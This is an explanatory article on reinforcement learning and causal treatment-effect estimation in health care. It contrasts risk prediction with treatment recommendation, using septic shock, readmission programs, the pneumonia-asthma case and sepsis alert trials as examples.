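# From predicting patient risk to recommending treatment: reinforcement learning in health care and its safety problems

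## What is the difference between predicting a patient's health and recommending a treatment?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a computer to choose the action in each situation that will collect the most reward over time. In health care, the situations are patients' conditions, the actions are treatments, and the reward is a number that scores how the patient fares. Researchers have used RL to derive rules for treatments such as giving fluids in sepsis, setting ventilators and dosing insulin. Almost all of this work trains the computer on records of past care, and very little of it has reached patients.

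Interest in RL grew out of a limit of older medical machine learning, which mostly estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, return to hospital or die. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of RL in health care, describes such models as good at answering "what will happen?" but unable to answer "what should be done?" That summary is fair, but it leaves out a step between forecasting and recommending, which is to estimate how much difference a treatment makes. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from making that estimate.

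### One patient, three outputs

Suppose a 58-year-old man is in intensive care with septic shock (he and his figures are invented). Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. In septic shock, the blood vessels widen and respond poorly to the signals that would narrow them, so blood pressure drops and the organs get too little blood. More than 40% of such patients die in hospital, according to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

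Besides antibiotics, treatment consists largely of raising the patient's blood pressure. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international guidelines, suggests intravenous fluid first, then, if the pressure stays low, a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The initial target for most adults is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg. Norepinephrine is the first choice, and the panel suggests adding vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026) notes that too much fluid or norepinephrine can do harm, and that only about half of patients respond to fluid at all. So staff revisit the doses hour by hour, and nobody has settled when to start vasopressin.

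The man in the example has had his fluid and is on a rising dose of norepinephrine. Should he get vasopressin as well? A computer might offer his doctors any of these:

- a risk: he has a 30% chance of dying in hospital;
- a treatment effect: adding vasopressin lowers that chance by 5 percentage points;
- a recommendation: start vasopressin now and review in an hour.

The 30% comes from a risk model, which estimates the probability of a future outcome from a patient's recorded characteristics. APACHE IV is a real risk model in wide use. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, explain that it uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, including physiological measurements, long-term illnesses, the admission diagnosis and treatments given. It combines these data using logistic regression, a formula that weights each item and turns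 the total into a probability of death. Hospitals mainly use the model to compare themselves with one another, since a unit can check its actual deaths against the number predicted for patients as sick as its own. This comparison requires only a forecast, so the formula doesn't need to recommend which drug to give.

The 5 points, by contrast, are a treatment effect, which is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with a treatment and without it. Statisticians call the two possible results potential outcomes, and only one of them will happen. Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, points out that most of any subject's potential outcomes are missing from the data, because a record contains only the result of the treatment the subject had. If the man receives vasopressin and lives, his chart cannot show whether he would have lived without it. Researchers therefore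 estimate effects by comparing groups of people, but comparable groups are hard to find.

### Confounding, and what randomisation does about it

A plain comparison of death rates can mislead, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' data on intensive-care patients in Boston. Of the patients who received vasopressin on top of norepinephrine, 53.8% died in hospital, against 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. Doctors had added vasopressin for the sicker patients, so the higher death rate doesn't show that the drug was harmful. When shock set in, the median vasopressor dose in the vasopressin group was already 0.38 micrograms per kilogram per minute (counted as norepinephrine), compared with 0.15 in the other group, and their blood lactate, a marker of poor circulation, was also higher. After the researchers adjusted for 24 baseline characteristics, the gap of almost 16 points shrank to an estimated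 1.6 points for deaths within 14 days. The 95% confidence interval ran from 7.8 points fewer deaths to 5.5 points more, which is consistent with no effect and also with the 5-point benefit in the example.

This distortion is called confounding. It occurs when something influences both the treatment given and the outcome, so that its influence looks like an effect of the treatment. Adjustment can directly account only for confounders that were recorded. For example, a doctor who notices mottled skin, one of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's suggestive signs of unstable shock, may add a second drug sooner. If the mottled skin isn't recorded, that patient can look identical in the data to a patient without it. Murphy's method, like most that work from past records, has to assume that there are no such unmeasured confounders.

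A randomised trial removes the need for that assumption by letting chance decide who receives which treatment. Sicker patients then end up in both groups about equally often, whether or not anybody recorded what made them sicker. In one such trial, VASST, summarised by NEJM Clinician, researchers randomly assigned 778 patients with septic shock to low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine, and neither patients nor staff knew which. However, Zhang and colleagues regard the major trials of added vasopressin as inconclusive, and describe an unconfirmed hint of better survival in less severe shock. A trial also estimates the average effect across its participants, and the effect for a particular 58-year-old may be larger or smaller.

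### From an effect to a policy

"Start vasopressin now and review in an hour" is an instruction for one moment. It comes from a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state a patient might be in. The same policy also covers this patient an hour later, when his blood pressure has recovered, and the patient in the next bed. Knowing a treatment's effect is not enough to determine the policy. Someone still has to compare vasopressin with the other options, decide whether waiting an hour would be better, and allow for what the staff will do afterwards.

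A policy can be a simple rule written by people. Murphy's example is Fast Track, a trial of a programme for young children with behavioural problems. Each semester a family counsellor filled in a six-item questionnaire about how the family was functioning, with low scores meaning greater need. Families that scored 8 or less got 16 home visits the next semester, those that scored 9 to 16 got 8, and those that scored higher got 4. The study's designers had little to guide their choice of cut-offs, and Murphy aimed to estimate good ones from data.

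Researchers can randomise policies just as they randomise drugs. The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (2025), compares two rules for when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors start it either when the other vasopressors reach a combined dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute or when they reach 0.4. Whole hospitals follow one rule or the other, but doctors may depart from it for an individual patient. The investigators picked both thresholds from the range of ordinary American practice, whereas RL is meant to search a much larger set of possible rules for the best one.

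### The same patient in the language of reinforcement learning

To run that search, a researcher has to describe the man's care as a sequence of decisions. Each decision starts from a state, which is what is known about him, such as his age, blood pressure, lactate and current drug doses. The action is the treatment chosen, such as adding vasopressin or changing nothing. An hour later he is in a new state, and the next decision is due. In the usual formulation, a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything in his history that matters. This requirement is hard to meet because, as Zhao (2026) cautions in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a clinical state is an imperfect record of the patient's condition.

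The reward is the number that scores the result. Perera and colleagues describe designs that combine quick rewards, such as one for an improving severity score, with a late one for survival. In the man's case, a designer might give a small positive reward each time his pressure returns to target and a large one if he leaves hospital alive. The choice of reward matters a good deal because the computer will optimise for whatever the number measures. In Zhao's example, a reward for short stays can favour sending people home too early.

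Since rewards arrive at different times, the designer also sets a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, that fixes how much a later reward counts now. The total to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present decision, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on. With hourly decisions and γ = 0.99, a reward for survival that arrives three days from now (72 steps) counts for a little under half its face value. With γ = 0.9 it counts for about one two-thousandth, and the rule that comes out will care about the next few hours of blood pressure and hardly at all about whether the man lives. With γ = 1, timing makes no difference.

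RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In principle, this accounts for delayed consequences that a one-step prediction would miss. A dose that raises blood pressure immediately but damages the heart days later should score badly, if the reward and the data capture the damage.

### Why the learning happens on old records

In its original form, RL learns by trial and error. A program can harmlessly lose many thousands of board games while it learns which moves work. A program that learned vasopressor dosing this way would have to give some patients bad doses to find out which doses are bad. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call the risks of such exploration unjustifiable outside a formal trial.

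In a few areas, researchers can experiment with little risk to patients. Zhao describes phone-based programmes that randomly vary their activity suggestions and learn from how users respond. A poor suggestion only irritates the user briefly. For type 1 diabetes, researchers can experiment on virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. For septic shock, no action is harmless, and the agency has so far not accepted a simulator for this purpose.

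The remaining option is offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of past records without new experiments. The records show what clinicians did and what happened next. The way those clinicians chose treatments is called the behaviour policy, and offline RL tries to find a better policy using only these records. Confounding is again a problem because the clinicians did not assign treatments at random.

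### Where the records come from

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file on a patient, including measurements, laboratory results, orders, drugs given, diagnoses and notes. Nearly 96% of US hospitals had an electronic health record system by 2015. Hospitals built these systems to deliver care and bill for it, and few open them to outsiders. Intensive care is the main exception. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, note that several large collections of intensive care data are public, and that the data are unusually dense because the patients need close monitoring.

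The best known is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It began with about 90 patients whose details staff typed in from paper. The current version, described in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. The curators remove names and other identifiers and shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the interval between a blood test and the next change of dose, which any study of sequential decisions requires. The data include deaths up to a year after discharge. Researchers gain access by completing a training course and signing a data use agreement.

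MIMIC covers one hospital. The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers 208 hospitals across the United States, with 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients admitted in 2014 and 2015. Its data come from a remote-monitoring service run by Philips, and access requires similar training and a similar agreement. Researchers often develop a rule on one database and check it on the other.

These totals shrink quickly when researchers study a specific question. Zhang and colleagues began with every stay in both databases and looked for adults in septic shock who had started on norepinephrine and whose treatment was not certain in advance. They found 2,415 patients in MIMIC-IV and only 568 in eICU, the larger database. Gaps in the records may partly explain the low eICU count, since Pollard and colleagues report that 56 of the 208 eICU hospitals have no data in the table of drug infusions.

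Public access to data has also shaped what people study. The review *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (2025) found that MIMIC is the most used of the open intensive-care databases, and that sepsis and blood circulation are among the most common subjects. Sepsis has become the standard test case for RL in medicine. Zhao says this is because its treatment is sequential, the stakes are high and data is available.

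### A short history

Statisticians were learning treatment rules from data before the idea became associated with AI. They call such a rule a dynamic treatment regime, and *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) credits Murphy's 2003 paper and work by Robins in 2004 with pioneering the search for the best one. Robins had been developing ways to estimate the effects of given regimes since 1986, and Murphy already listed reinforcement learning among the fields working on the same mathematical problem. Deep RL, which uses neural networks to handle complicated states, reached intensive care in 2016, when Nemati and colleagues used an earlier version of MIMIC to learn doses of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), a review, describes their reward, which was high when a clotting test came back between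 60 and 100 seconds. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), applied deep RL to sepsis. The AI Clinician, a system for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses, followed in 2018 and made the subject widely known. Many more policies followed, nearly all judged on old records, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers turned to whether any of them work in practice. Zhao's review, from September 2026, ranks the field by its evidence for improving care. In November Frost and colleagues reported on 50 studies of offline RL in health care published since 2016. Three tested their models prospectively in people, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

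## Why does knowing a patient's risk not tell you what to do?

The invented man with septic shock had a 30% chance of dying in hospital. That figure is the death rate among similar earlier patients under the care they happened to get, which included vasopressin for some but not others. To decide whether to add vasopressin, his doctors need to know his risk with it and his risk without it, and they cannot work out either from the 30% figure.

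### Two probabilities

In symbols, a risk model estimates

P(outcome | characteristics)

where the bar means "given". A decision needs

P(outcome | characteristics, do(action))

for every action on offer. The do( ), a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets the action, whatever the doctors would otherwise have chosen. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, write the same quantity as Pr[Yᵃ = 1 | X], the probability that a patient with characteristics X would have the outcome Y under action a. Subtract one such probability from another and the result is a treatment effect.

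The two kinds of probability can differ widely. Suppose doctors treat 80% of patients of a certain type, whose risk is 10% with the treatment and 40% without it. A risk model fitted to their records will predict a risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. That forecast is correct as long as doctors keep treating these patients as before. But if a doctor considers 16% low and withholds the treatment, the patient's risk is 40%. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues call the 16% a risk "under current care" and add that few developers define what current care was.

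Adding the treatment to the model as one more characteristic, then switching it on and off, can't reliably show what changing the treatment would do. This gives P(outcome | characteristics, action), without the do, so it describes people whose doctors had reasons for choosing that action. Van Geloven and colleagues try it on PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model gives a risk of 15%. With the tablets switched off in the model, the risk falls to 11%. This is not a reason for her to stop taking them, because people on the tablets are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model omits. Fitting the model only to people who don't take the tablets would not help, since it would again give about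 11%, the risk of a healthier group.

Researchers still do this regularly. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models that predict outcomes for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

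### A thousand places for three thousand patients

The gap between risk and benefit matters most when there isn't enough of a treatment to go round. Take three groups of 1,000 patients and a preventive programme with 1,000 places (all the figures are invented):

| Group | Event rate untreated | Event rate treated | Events prevented by treating all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 20 |
| B | 30% | 18% | 120 |
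| C | 10% | 9% | 10 |

A hospital that ranks patients by risk gives every place to group A and prevents 20 events. If it ranks them by treatment effect, group B gets the places and the hospital prevents 120. Choosing patients at random would prevent about 50, so in this example ranking by risk prevents fewer events than random choice, even though the risk model is perfectly accurate.

Something similar may have happened at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. In 2016 and 2017, its 21 hospitals in Northern California introduced a programme to keep discharged patients from coming back. A case manager telephoned patients for 30 days and booked a visit to their own doctor. Patients entered the programme if a model predicted at least a 25% risk of readmission or death. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues,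 2020) estimates how much the programme changed each patient's risk. It uses a causal forest, which sorts patients into many small groups chosen to differ in their response and compares treated with untreated patients within each group. The estimated effect was largest for patients with a predicted risk of roughly 15% to 35%, and shrank towards zero for those at higher risk.

By these estimates, the risk rule prevented 1,246 readmissions a year with about 40,000 interventions. With almost the same number of interventions, the hospitals could have treated the fifth of patients with the largest estimated effects at each level of risk, and prevented 2,478. (The abstract's "nearly four times as many" refers to a plan with about two and a half times as many interventions.)

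The first figure is more reliable because it agrees with an earlier estimate of 1,210 from another method. The figure of 2,478 depends on how patients below the 25% line would respond, and none of them had been in the programme. The researchers inferred their response from patients above the line with similar characteristics. About five-sixths of hospital stays were below the line, so a plan that takes a fifth of every risk band would give most of its places to patients in whom nobody has observed the programme's effect.

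The riskiest patients might gain little from a telephone call. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose future costs are high but who cannot use a care manager's help. Someone who has just started insulin, or whose pharmacy has refused a prescription over an insurance problem, may have a much lower risk and a problem that one call can solve.

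### Pneumonia and asthma

The risk model in the Kaiser case at least identified patients who were in danger. A model can also rate such patients as lower risk, as a project from the mid-1990s shows. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a program for extracting simple rules from the records produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

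Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides by Caruana (2017), adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. So P(death | asthma) was low, while P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)) was high, as far as any doctor could judge. If a hospital had used the first probability to decide who could go home, it would have taken away the care that made that probability low.

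A more accurate model would have reproduced the pattern more faithfully. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma rule too. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they worried that they couldn't inspect the networks for similar patterns, such as a lower risk for pregnant women. They chose the less accurate logistic regression for use with patients because they could see its weight for asthma and change it by hand.

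Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of model, accurate but still readable, to 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. They propose that experts delete or redraw such curves. That would make the model safer, but an expert who redraws the asthma curve has to guess how high to put it. The records contain little evidence because hospitals seldom left asthma patients to recover at home.

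### Predicting the risk under each option

van Geloven and colleagues want developers to estimate the risks that a decision needs, an approach they call prediction under interventions. For the man in septic shock, the output would be a pair of figures, say 32% without vasopressin and 27% with it. (If doctors had given the drug to 40% of otherwise identical patients, an ordinary risk model would blend the two into the familiar 30%.) The pair is more useful than the 5-point difference alone. A patient whose untreated risk is 1% may reasonably decline a treatment however well it works, and one whose outlook is dismal even with treatment may prefer to go without. In such cases a single figure is enough, as long as it is the risk under a stated option.

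A treatment option has to be defined precisely, because the same patient's risk differs with the definition. Luijken and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the *Annals* article, use the choice between vaginal delivery and caesarean section in a high-risk pregnancy as an example. "The risk with vaginal delivery" might mean the risk if nobody performs a caesarean in the next 72 hours, whatever happens. It might also mean the risk if staff perform one whenever usual practice calls for it, or as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. Staff will also want a new estimate every hour, and each estimate has to account for what has happened since the last.

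The data must be richer than an ordinary risk model requires. van Geloven and colleagues ask for:

- the dates on which each patient started and stopped the treatment;
- the factors that influenced the choice of treatment as well as the outcome, including those that change over time, even if the finished model won't use them as predictors;
- predictors measured before the treatment could alter them;
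- a common starting point, the moment of decision, from which to follow treated and untreated patients alike.

Getting the third item wrong nearly affected policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model fitted to the records of 17 million British adults showed a lower risk of death from COVID-19 for smokers. One likely reason is that the model also adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes, and so removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The model's developers had warned against reading it causally, yet France came close to leaving smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. The last item guards against a different error. If researchers classify patients by treatments that began some days into follow-up, patients have to survive until they start the drug to count as treated, which makes the drug seem to improve survival more than it does.

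Even with such data, the estimates are valid only if certain assumptions are true. The main one is again that there are no unmeasured confounders, which no analysis of the same records can confirm. Another is overlap, which means doctors must have used each option often enough in similar patients. Marafino and colleagues say each patient needs a "virtual twin", someone alike in every recorded respect who got the other treatment, and the asthmatic patients had few of these.

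Researchers can use ordinary prediction methods to compare treatments when the data come from a randomised trial. But trials tend to be small and selective. Participants also stop taking their tablets or drop out, so researchers still need causal methods to estimate what would happen to a patient who stayed on a drug for five years.

Luijken and colleagues would rather show patients and doctors the risks under each option and let them discuss these than have a computer recommend one. Patients and doctors weigh outcomes differently and change their minds, and a rule that is optimal over several decisions gives its best result only if staff follow it at each one. Reinforcement learning goes further, since its designers use the reward to decide in advance how much each outcome matters.

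### When the sickest patients gain the most

Hospitals that rank patients by risk have a good argument on their side. Suppose a treatment prevents one event in five, whoever the patient is. In groups A, B and C it would then lower the risk by 12, 6 and 2 percentage points, and the order by benefit would match the order by risk. This follows from

absolute benefit = untreated risk × relative reduction

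where the relative reduction is the share of the risk that the treatment removes. If that share is the same for everybody, a hospital can fill its places correctly without estimating anyone's individual treatment effect.

Some treatments do seem to have a larger absolute benefit for patients at higher risk. The ALL-IN trial tested integrated care for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a later analysis, found no sign that the relative effect on deaths changed with a patient's risk, but the absolute reduction was 3.3 percentage points in the quarter of patients at lowest risk and 12.0 in the quarter at highest risk. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compared two classes of blood pressure drug in three databases and found negligible absolute benefits in patients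 at low risk of a heart attack.

Even if a treatment's relative effect varies, ranking patients by risk also ranks them by absolute benefit, as long as the relative effect weakens more slowly than the risk grows. In the REDUCE-IT trial, icosapent ethyl, a purified fish-oil drug, appeared to cut the rate of major cardiovascular events by about 40% in the lowest-risk quarter of patients and only about 20% in the highest-risk quarter, though that difference could be due to chance. According to *Effects of icosapent ethyl according to baseline residual risk*, the absolute reduction was still larger in the highest-risk quarter, at about 6 percentage points compared with 4 in the lowest-risk quarter.

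Drugs that lower LDL cholesterol may be at that limit in people who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* (2026) pooled 17 trials. Where 1% of untreated participants had an event each year, a standard reduction in cholesterol prevented 36% of events; where 3% did, it prevented 13%. Those are absolute reductions of 0.36 and 0.39 percentage points a year. People with three times the risk gained almost the same benefit, so a risk score would be nearly useless for choosing whom to treat. This compares trials that may have differed in more than risk, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of patients within one trial.

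*Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* warns that even a little harm from a treatment can keep its relative benefit from being the same at every level of risk. If the treatment that prevents a fifth of events also causes an event in 3% of the people who take it, the net gains in the three groups become 9, 3 and −1 percentage points. Risk still puts the groups in the right order, but it doesn't show where treatment starts to do more harm than good, so a hospital with places to spare would treat group C and harm it.

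The formula also requires the untreated risk, which is easy to overlook. A model of risk under current care would have put the asthmatic patients near the bottom of the list, even if the effect of intensive care were constant across patients.

A more practical defence of risk scores is that treatment effects are hard to estimate. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by treatment effect, using data from five randomised trials. Ranking by risk tended to beat a lottery, so groups A, B and C are an unfavourable case for it. Ranking by effect had the potential to do more good, but real datasets could be too small to show reliably who benefits. With simulated estimates that were more accurate, ranking by effect did better than ranking by risk unless policymakers had an extreme preference for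 helping high-risk people, whether or not they benefited.

It is hard to predict who will benefit most from a treatment. In ALL-IN, predictions meant to separate patients who benefited more from those who benefited less scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Searching a trial for subgroups doesn't easily solve the problem. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) describes a subgroup finding from SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment, in which the benefit for Black participants seemed to depend on whether they lived alone. That finding may be right, but *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (2025), a review, notes that comparing one subgroup after another is prone to both false alarms and missed effects. For a hospital with little data, a decent estimate of untreated risk may be a better guide than a poor estimate of benefit.

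### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions don't require knowing a treatment effect. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because umbrellas don't affect the weather. It contrasts this with deciding whether to hold a rain dance, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain.

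They put the distinction in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the decision's direct value, which depends on Y, as the value of carrying an umbrella depends on whether it rains. The second is the value the decision has through changing Y. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast of Y is all one needs. A rain dance has no direct value, so the first term is zero and the decision depends on whether the dance causes rain.

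Their medical example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is painful and wasteful for a patient who will die within the year. Using insurance claims from 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010, Kleinberg and colleagues predicted who would die between one and twelve months afterwards. Overall, 4.2% died in that period, but among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. Giving those operations to eligible patients at average risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, the public insurance scheme, and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or between three and four for each futile operation avoided.

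The example works because a knee replacement has little effect on whether someone survives the year. The researchers left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused. They also had to assume that the patients most likely to die didn't stand to gain the most relief, because otherwise the risk of death would not be enough to rank them. As some support for this, they report that high-risk patients had made about as many visits for joint pain, and had about as much physiotherapy and as many injections, as everyone else.

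Doctors give vasopressin in septic shock to help the patient survive, but a forecast of survival cannot show whether the drug will help. Most treatment decisions are like this. Even a system that only makes forecasts may affect what happens once people act on them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, treat any prediction system in use as a policy intervention, because it changes how decision-makers behave.

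### Who is pressing for systems that recommend

Among researchers, Perera and colleagues argue most forcefully for reinforcement learning. They say ordinary predictive models learn from fixed snapshots of data and answer one question at a time, while care is a chain of decisions whose effects may show up much later. In their view, reinforcement learning suits this problem better because it learns which actions lead to good long-term results, and they call it "the truly transformative paradigm". They work at two universities in Singapore and declare a grant from a public health school at one of them.

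Perera and colleagues are right that care is sequential, but their contrast between predicting and acting makes the step from one to the other look easier than it is. They describe RL as learning by trial and error, whereas offline RL has to infer what each action would have led to. This means repeatedly predicting outcomes under interventions, which requires the same assumptions about confounders and overlap as a single such prediction. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, warning that a learned policy may inherit biases from the data, and that one that seems to beat doctors on old records may only be imitating flawed care in a complicated way.

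The other advocates are companies that sell software and services for managing the health of large populations. John Frownfelter, then chief medical officer of Jvion, told AJMC, a managed-care journal, that predictive analytics would soon be "very passé". He said that Jvion's alternative, prescriptive analytics, identifies which interventions will change a patient's outcome, and spoke of fewer hospital admissions and less pain, but gave no figures. Lightbeam (2022) announced that it was buying Jvion's prescriptive software. Its chief data scientist, Chen (2026), later made much the same argument in *Healthcare doesn't have a prediction problem. It has an action problem*, complaining that risk scores give care teams "lists without levers". Both executives were promoting largely the same product line.

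Chen's complaint is sound, but the proposed solution repeats the original mistake. Chen wants software to show which factors "drive" each patient's risk, such as poor transport or lack of food, so that staff can act on them. But a factor can raise a patient's predicted risk even if changing it would not lower the actual risk. In PREDICT, for example, taking blood pressure tablets raises the predicted risk, so a list of drivers could put the tablets near the top. To know which factors are worth acting on, staff would need an estimate of what happens when each one is changed, and Chen offers none.

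Waymark, which provides care management to people on Medicaid, the American insurance scheme for those on low incomes, has tested the idea on patients. Sheth and colleagues followed 9,266 people in Washington State, all from the 30% at highest predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics kept contacting patients in order of risk, while the other switched to contacting them in order of estimated benefit from the service. The top thirds of the two lists had only about 20% of their patients in common. After the switch, the benefit-ranked group had 92 fewer acute visits per 1,000 patient-months than the expected 188.

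Halving hospital use by reordering a call list would be remarkable, especially since staff engaged fewer than a third of the patients. Averaged over all patients, the estimated effect on those they engaged accounts for about 64 of the 92 visits, though the margins of error are wide enough to cover the difference. Waymark and the clinics' managers decided together which clinics would switch, based on which were ready, rather than randomising them. The researchers calculated that a fairly modest unrecorded difference between the groups could explain the result. All but one of the authors are Waymark employees with stock options, and the company earns its money from a share of the savings when patients stay out of hospital. The study also still used the risk model to make the initial selection, so it compares two ways of ordering high-risk patients and doesn't show whether people at lower risk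 would have gained more.

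## What happens when a risk score is put to use without a recommended action?

Waymark's staff had a service to offer the people on their list, but many hospital risk scores come with no instructions. A computer calculates that a patient on a ward is likely to deteriorate, a colour or message appears on a screen, and the staff decide what to do. Such a score doesn't estimate the benefit of treatment, but it could still help if doctors already have a treatment that works and are only slow to notice who needs it. Sepsis alerts are meant to help in this way. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* that patients do better with prompt antibiotics and fluids, and that staff often give these late because they recognise the sepsis late.

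### Good predictions, unchanged outcomes

An alert can predict which patients are at high risk without improving their outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of the ward patients who set off the alert died, compared with 1.2% of those who did not. Notifying a nurse of the risk did not change how many flagged patients died or went to intensive care.

More than a decade later, *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a richer display. It used continuous heart and breathing signals to plot how each patient's risk was changing, and staff were trained to read it. Patients in beds with the display did no better than the others. This null result is weaker than it looks, because clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the display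 beds, and the analysis excluded those patients. Clinicians tended to move sicker patients into the display beds, so they seem to have found the displays useful.

Trials of electronic sepsis screening have had mixed results. Arabi and colleagues list two randomised trials in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, in which screening improved neither treatment nor survival. They also list a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in which patients went home sooner and fewer died.

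Pooled results look much better than this. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies of sepsis alerts and estimated that the alerts cut the risk of death by 29%, but only 6 of the studies were randomised, and the review used the other 30 as the starting point for its estimate. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* estimated a 19% reduction from 18 studies.

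Most of the older studies compared a hospital before and after it switched an alert on, and Arabi and colleagues describe how this comparison can show a benefit where there is none. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis a year, and 20 of those patients die. It installs an alert, which identifies 50 milder cases that nobody would have labelled as sepsis before, and one of these patients dies. The death rate in sepsis falls from 20% to 14% even though the alert has saved nobody.

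Other widely quoted figures compare alerts that staff answered with alerts they didn't. TREWS, a sepsis alert that uses machine learning, ran at five Johns Hopkins sites across more than 760,000 patient encounters, according to Scientific American. Freethink reports that mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This comparison is open to confounding, because patients whose alerts get a quick answer may differ from the rest in ways the record doesn't show.

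*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has a further problem in how it grouped patients. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, it classed the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours as guided by the software and the rest as usual care. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the guided group (1.06% against 2.07%). But a patient whose heart stopped before staff responded would count as usual care, which could make the software look more effective than it was.

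### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, published in *JAMA* in 2025, avoids most of these problems. It randomised whole wards in five Saudi hospitals and counted deaths among everyone admitted to them, so finding more mild cases could not bias the result in the alert's favour. The alert used a simple score called qSOFA, which gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness. It was triggered when a patient scored two points within 12 hours.

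Part of the response was set in advance. A pop-up message told the nurse to inform the medical team and record having done so. The doctor had to assess the patient and record whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Arabi and colleagues left treatment to the team, which was trained in the international guidelines, but they did not check whether anyone followed them. On the control wards, the computer calculated the same score without alerting staff.

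The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards started without the alert and groups of wards switched to it at intervals, in random order, until all had it. Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive care trials, gives the results for 60,055 admissions. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without, but after adjustment, screening lowered the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

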